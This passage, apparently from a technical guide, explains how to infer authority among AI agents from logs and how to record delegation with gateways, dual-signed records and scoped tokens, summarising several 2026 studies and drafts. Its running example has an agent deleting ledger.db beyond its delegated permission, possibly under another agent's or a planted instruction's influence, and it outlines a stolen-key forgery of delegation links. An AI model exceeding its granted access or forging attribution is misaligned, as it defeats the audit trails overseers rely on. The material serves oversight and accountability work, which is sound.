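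The 66 emails in the example office scored 0.24 for hierarchy on the agony measure. To see how easily chance could produce that score, the investigator can keep the number of emails between each pair and toss a coin for the direction of each one. The shuffled emails score about 0.15 on average, and roughly one shuffle in eight reaches 0.24. The office's real hierarchy is therefore hard to distinguish from chance in a single month of email.

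The shuffle should change the direction of all progress notices produced by the same software setting together, because they aren't independent evidence. Even if the proposed hierarchy fits the real logs better than the shuffled ones, that wouldn't show that the direction of messages reflects authority.

#### The same team on another occasion

Repeated runs show whether a pattern is a property of the system or of a single run. Destefanis and Aste collected data on their leaderless coding teams twice, with identical prompts and the same model. To measure how fast the number of messages grew with team size, they estimated an exponent k, where the number of messages is proportional to nᵏ for a team of n agents.

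On the task that split a specification between agents, the exponents relating message count to team size were incompatible between the two collections, at 1.76 in one (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 1.96) and 2.44 in the other (2.32 to 2.57). Doubling the team would multiply the messages by about 3.4 with the first exponent and 5.4 with the second. Message counts differed significantly in 13 of the 27 configurations compared. In one configuration, runs averaged 31.4 messages in one collection and 2.0 in the other.

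On the task that arranged the work in a chain, the exponents were 1.92 and 1.93, and none of the 27 comparisons showed a significant difference. Destefanis and Aste think this is because a chain largely dictates who must coordinate with whom, while the other task left the agents free to organise themselves. An investigator should therefore be most cautious about systems whose agents choose their own contacts.

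The confidence intervals were narrow, so someone with only one of the two collections would have seen a precise estimate and had no reason to doubt it. Twenty runs from one session may therefore be less informative than ten from each of two sessions.

Destefanis and Aste compared amounts of traffic, not rankings, and a ranking could stay the same while the traffic changes. An investigator can test whether a ranking is stable by counting the runs in which one agent ranks above another. If the orchestrator ranks above B in 19 of 20 runs and the reviewer ranks above B in 11 of 20, only the orchestrator's position above B is stable enough to report. However, new runs show how the system usually behaves, and the run in which the file disappeared may have been unusual.

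#### Testing the method where the answer is known

The best way to measure a method's error rate is to test it on systems whose hierarchy is already known, for example from delegation records. The test should include teams with no superior, because otherwise a method that always names one would seem more accurate than it is.

Suppose an investigator tests a method on 50 teams with an orchestrator and 50 flat teams. The method correctly identifies the orchestrator in 45 of the first group and identifies nobody in the other five. It also identifies a superior in 20 of the flat teams. It has found 90% of the orchestrators, but only 45 of the 65 superiors it identified (69%) were real. The 69% figure will be lower if flat teams are more common among the systems under investigation than in the test.

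The test systems need to resemble the real one in their models, communication protocol and type of task. A method that works on teams that send one-way assignments may not work on a system in which every request gets a reply. The investigator should also test the method on teams that were not used to choose its settings.

### Reporting the result

A report on an agent hierarchy should make separate claims about contact, influence and authority, with a confidence level for each. The following example, which uses invented replay results, shows how it might describe the reviewer's part in the missing-file case.

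| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contact: the reviewer wrote to B before the deletion | A logged message at 10:11 | High |
| Influence: the message made B more likely to delete ledger.db | B deleted it in 17 of 20 replays with the message and 6 of 20 without it | Moderate, because all the replays came from one session |
| Authority: the reviewer had the right to order the deletion | None: the log doesn't include the reviewer's prompt or the developer's settings | Undetermined |

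If tests on known systems have produced an error rate, the report should give that rate instead of a word such as "likely". It should also list every check the investigator tried and say which ones failed.

The investigator should state as fact that one agent is another's superior only if a record independent of the traffic between them shows that it had the right to give the orders. This record could be a system prompt, a permission rule that covers giving instructions, or a statement from someone who could grant that right. A record that an agent was technically able to delete a file isn't enough.

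Without such a record, an investigator can at most name a probable superior, and only if the result meets requirements set before the analysis began. The ranking should hold under different reasonable graph rules, do better than rankings from shuffled logs, and recur in separate sessions. The method should also have an acceptable error rate on similar systems. How accurate it must be depends on the consequences: a 69% chance of being right may be good enough for deciding whose prompt to read first, but not for deciding who is to blame for a lost file.

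If the result fails any of these requirements, the report should name no superior and should list the records that could settle the question. For the reviewer, those are its own system prompt, B's system prompt and the developer's settings on the day of the deletion.

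## Recording delegation when logs cannot settle who authorised what

The prompts and settings that could settle the reviewer's case help only if somebody kept them. Even then, they may show what an agent was generally allowed to do but not which grant of authority covered a particular action. Mishra and Sharad (2026) proved in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that standard telemetry, the data software automatically records about its own activity, can't fill this gap. The alternative is to record delegation while the agents are working.

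### Two assignments that fit the same log

In Mishra and Sharad's example, one agent works under two delegations at once. Suppose the first, d₁, is the finance team's request to update a report in Drive, a file store, and the second, d₂, is the sales team's request to post a summary in Slack, a chat app. The agent can also read Confluence, a company wiki. The log has six events.

| Event | Action | Trace |
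|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read a Drive file | A |
| e₂ | Read Slack messages | B |
| e₃ | Read another Drive file | A |
| e₄ | Read a Confluence page | B |
| e₅ | Post in Slack | B |
| e₆ | Write to a Drive file | A |

A trace is a set of events that the software has linked by cause and effect. Mishra and Sharad give two rules for assigning the events. One puts everything in trace A under d₁, and the other puts everything in Drive under d₁. Both rules put the same events, e₁, e₃ and e₆, under d₁, so the example as printed contains only one assignment. Moving the Confluence page produces a second.

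| | d₁ (finance) | d₂ (sales) |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment 1 | e₁, e₃, e₆ | e₂, e₄, e₅ |
| Assignment 2 | e₁, e₃, e₄, e₆ | e₂, e₅ |

The log would be identical under either assignment, because one trace can contain work for two delegations. If only the finance team is allowed to read the Confluence page, the agent behaved properly under assignment 2, but under assignment 1 it read the page for a team that wasn't allowed to see it.

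The general proof doesn't depend on this example. Let E be the events, C the causal links between them, and a their recorded attributes, such as time, agent and tool. Let M be the true assignment of events to delegations. Standard telemetry includes everything except M:

F(E, C, a, M) = (E, C, a).

Changing which events are assigned to which delegation doesn't change the telemetry, so nobody can work out the true assignment from it. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. For example, six events can be divided between two delegations in 62 ways if each gets at least one, and all 62 produce the same log.

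### What the proof leaves possible

The proof assumes that the recorded attributes carry no information about delegation, but in real logs they sometimes do. For example, a developer might give the agent a separate account for each task, or the Slack post might mention the Confluence page. An investigator could then rule out some assignments, perhaps all but one.

The proof also rules out only guaranteed recovery, so an investigator may still guess better than chance. Suppose that in similar systems with known delegations, 95% of events belong to the same delegation as the rest of their trace. The investigator could then assign e₄ to the sales team with about 95% confidence. But that figure comes from the other systems, and the investigator could not tell from this log whether e₄ was an exception.

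Mishra and Sharad tested such guesses on simulated logs of three kinds of work: parallel reading across several tools, teams of agents, and tasks with many retries. They measured recall, the share of a delegation's events that a method found. Grouping events by trace alone had a median recall of 6% for parallel reading and 4% for retries. A hybrid method that also used sessions, time windows and the names of users, agents and tools had a median recall of 100% for all three kinds of work.

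The hybrid method's perfect recall is less impressive than it looks, because a method that put the whole log into one group would also achieve it. None of the study's measures counts the events that a method wrongly includes. Mishra and Sharad also attribute some of the scores to one method in the text and to another in the table. The simulation suggests that logs contain useful clues, but it doesn't show how often an investigator would assign an event correctly.

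### Why a trace doesn't show authority

The parent-child links in a trace connect each event to the events it triggered, so they show causation but do not establish who directs whom.

One grant of authority can cover events with no causal link between them. If a developer asks an agent to check three databases, the agent may start three separate traces and retry one an hour later. In Mishra and Sharad's simulation, the median delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces for parallel reading and 55 for tasks with retries. For teams of agents, the median was one piece, but only because the simulation gave each of those delegations a single connected trace.

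A single trace can also span more than one grant of authority. In the missing-file case, a trace from the orchestrator's 10:12 message to the deletion would look the same whether the orchestrator's authority covered the whole project or only the build folder.

Adding a session or task number to each event isn't enough to establish who authorised what. A retry may open a new session, and a subagent running on other software will have its own session. A number alone also doesn't show that one task came from another.

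### What to record

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. It labels each event as it happens with a delegation identifier, the time, the agent, the tool, the type of action and the person who first granted the authority. The gateway issues or checks the identifiers itself, because otherwise a compromised agent could attribute its actions to somebody else's delegation.

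When an agent delegates part of its task, the new delegation gets its own identifier and a pointer to the delegation it came from. The pointer is optional in Mishra and Sharad's minimal format, but a system with subagents needs it so that an investigator can collect everything that followed from the developer's original request.

That format has no fields for the limits or expiry of a grant. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) puts these in a separate delegation record, which also names who delegated to whom. Another type of record covers later changes, such as an approval or a revocation. An investigator can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment by going through the changes in order.

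If the gateway can't match an event to a delegation, it records the event as "unbound/unknown". A blank field could mean either that the agent acted without any delegation or that the recording failed.

The gateway can attach the right identifier only if it can match each tool call to a task. That is easy when each task has its own session. If an agent handles the finance and sales requests in one conversation, the gateway may receive only a call to read a page, with no indication of which request it serves. Developers should probably keep such tasks in separate sessions.

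#### One request through three agents

Suppose the developer from the missing-file example asks the orchestrator to clear out old build files. The orchestrator passes the job to B, and B starts a helper, D, for the temporary files. Each handoff adds one delegation record.

| Delegation | Time | From | To | Parent | Permitted | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| del-1 | 09:58 | Developer | Orchestrator | None | Read the project, delete in build/ | 12:00 |
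| del-2 | 10:02 | Orchestrator | B | del-1 | Delete in build/ | 11:00 |
| del-3 | 10:05 | B | D | del-2 | Delete in build/tmp/ | 10:30 |

The gateway then records what the agents do.

| Time | Agent | Action | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:08 | D | Delete build/tmp/a.log | del-3 |
| 10:14 | B | Delete data/ledger.db | del-2 |
| 10:20 | B | Read data/prices.csv | Unknown |
| 10:40 | D | Delete build/tmp/b.log | del-3 |

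D's first deletion was authorised, and the chain from del-3 to del-2 to del-1 leads back to the developer. D's second deletion was in the right folder but came ten minutes after del-3 expired. The investigator can't tell whether anyone authorised B to read the price file.

B's deletion of ledger.db was outside del-2, and the orchestrator could not have authorised it because del-1 didn't cover that file. On these records, the reviewer's message didn't authorise it either, because none of them gives the reviewer authority over B or the file. But if the developer could also grant authority through a settings file that bypasses the gateway, the missing record would be only weak evidence that the reviewer had no authority.

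The records don't show why B deleted the file. If the reviewer talked B into it, or B followed an instruction planted on a web page, the gateway would still record the deletion under del-2. The investigator would need replays to measure the reviewer's influence. Delegation records show who had formal authority over a choice, even if someone else had real authority.

#### Cost and coverage

In a small trial that produced about 70,000 events, the extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead in large systems. Answering a question took 1 to 3 steps with delegation identifiers, compared with 6 to 14 steps of matching and combining ordinary logs.

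The gateway can assign events perfectly only if they pass through it. In the simulation, about 80% of tool calls did. If a tool on the list of expected tools never appears in the records, an investigator can see that there may be a gap but not what happened in it. A company can force all its own agents' traffic through a gateway, but not another company's.

### Why both sides should sign

When agents belong to different companies, an investigator also needs a reason to trust each company's records. A digital signature provides one. The signer signs a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

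The obvious design is for each child agent's record to name its parent and include a hash of the parent's record, which is a short code that changes if the record changes. The company running the child then signs the new record. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, showed what goes wrong if someone steals that company's key. Suppose company P runs the parent and company Q runs the child:

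1. The thief steals Q's private key.
2. The thief finds any record that P has issued and computes its hash.
3. The thief writes a new record naming P's agent as the parent of Q's agent, includes the hash and signs with Q's key.
4. A verifier finds that the hash and signature are both correct, so it accepts the record.

P never agreed to this delegation, and the format has no place to record whether P agreed. Extending the hash to cover the entire chain would not fix this, because the thief can compute that hash too.

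Liu and Yu's solution is to make both companies sign the same text:

T = (protocol label, hash of P's record, all the fields of Q's record).

The verifier accepts the link only if T has valid signatures from both P and Q. A thief with only Q's key can't produce P's signature. The thief can't reuse an old signature from P either, because T includes every detail of the new record, so any change requires a new signature.

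This protection fails if the thief has both keys. It also doesn't protect links within one company, where the same key signs for parent and child. If the developer in the missing-file case runs all five agents under one key, a thief with that key could rewrite the chain. P must also be online to sign, and if it refuses or takes too long, the delegation doesn't go ahead.

#### Tests of the signatures

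Liu and Yu's verifier accepted none of the 27,000 faulty presentations they gave it, which included chains with a middle record missing or a record copied from another chain. The single-signature designs also passed this test, because it didn't involve stolen keys. The test shows that the program follows its rules, while the case for two signatures rests on the argument above. Liu and Yu also tried a false claim made with only the child's key, which the single-signature design accepted and the two-signature design rejected.

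They then ran a small workflow in which one agent delegated to another, which called a tool and a language model.

| Records | Average time per task | Size of the records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes |
| Child's signature only | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes |
| Both signatures | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes |

Two signatures can't be faster than one, so with only 30 tasks per row, some of these differences must be noise. The overhead is small in any case, because the language model took most of the time. In a separate test on three cloud servers, creating a two-signature record took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0. These figures exclude the time added by encrypted connections, which real companies would use.

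Payment records can use a similar idea. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a billing system for language models that carries a user's signed authorisation from caller to caller, with both sides taking part in each handoff.

### Tokens that carry the chain

Records help after something has gone wrong, but an authorisation token can also prevent the problem, because the agent presents the token with its request and the tool can check it before acting. (This token is a digital pass, unrelated to the tokens of text that models process.) Some designs put the whole chain of delegation inside the token.

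Macaroons and Biscuit, two older designs, let anyone who holds a token add restrictions to it but never remove them. The orchestrator could add "only in build/" before passing its token to B, and B could add "only in build/tmp/" before passing it to D. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) applies this to agents and has each one add a signed link. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) starts with a record of what a person authorised, and each agent adds a signed step to it.

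According to Liu and Yu's comparison, neither AIP nor HDP requires the parent to also sign each link, and HDP's design explicitly does not cover stolen keys. Two-signature records would therefore supplement these tokens, and a company could use both.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a signed chain proves that someone with the right key delegated authority, but not that a person intended the final action. If the developer signs a request to "clear out old material", the signature doesn't show whether ledger.db counts as old.

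### What current software provides

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked four widely used systems against eight requirements, including a chain of authority leading back to a person, permissions that can only narrow at each hop, and a complete audit log that reveals tampering. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building agents, met none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) fully met one requirement, short-lived credentials, and partly met five others. It had no way to ensure that permissions narrow from one agent to the next.

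Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access, so they have an interest in finding gaps. They ran a test system in LangGraph but based the other results on code or specifications. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add one. Still, an investigator shouldn't expect delegation records from a team built with the default settings.

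They also checked which existing standards could supply the missing parts. The table shows the results for the three requirements that matter most here. OAuth Token Exchange is a standard way to swap one token for another when acting on someone's behalf.

| Standard | Chain back to a person | Permissions only narrow | Complete, tamper-evident audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Yes | Partly | Partly |
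| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| MCP's authorisation rules | Partly | No | Partly |

These judgements come from reading the specifications, and some are debatable. For instance, the study gives MCP no credit for audit in its assessment of MCP itself, but partial credit in its comparison of standards. But none of the nine standards it examined fully met the audit requirement, so a developer who adopts one of these tokens still has to build the log.

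Research systems have similar gaps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of records, and the descriptions it reviewed did not show that the traces were tamper-evident. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

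### The state of the standards

A common format would let an investigator follow a delegation from one company's agents to another's. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal is the most developed attempt in this area at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under their design, users, agents and outside services each record their own part of an interaction, and a shared identifier connects the records. An investigator can then check an agent's own account against a service's record of what the agent did.

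The proposal is far from being a standard. The current version, dated 7 September 2026, is an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless renewed. Its field names are placeholders, and most of the detailed specifications it calls for don't exist yet. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked for an IETF session to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July.

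Other individual drafts address parts of the same problem. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that links records with hashes to make tampering detectable, with optional signatures. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) covers agents that delegate to agents or tools at other organisations. Companies that start recording delegation now will therefore have to choose a format that may not match anyone else's.

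Even a finished standard would depend on companies' cooperation. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude. Companies may also have legitimate reasons to share less, because the identifiers that let an investigator follow a request can show an outside service how large a job is, which agents worked on it and how they divided the work. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting identifiers so that only auditors can read them, and storing hashes in place of sensitive content.

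### Logs that already exist

None of this helps with a log from before the recording began. An investigator can add delegation identifiers to the old events, but each one is a guess about who authorised what and should be marked as a guess. Dated settings, approval emails or records of issued tokens may show which grants existed at the time, if the developer kept them. But if an agent held several grants at once, these records may not show which one covered a particular action.

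Rerunning the same system with a gateway can show how it normally delegates, but not whether somebody had given the reviewer extra authority on the day ledger.db disappeared.
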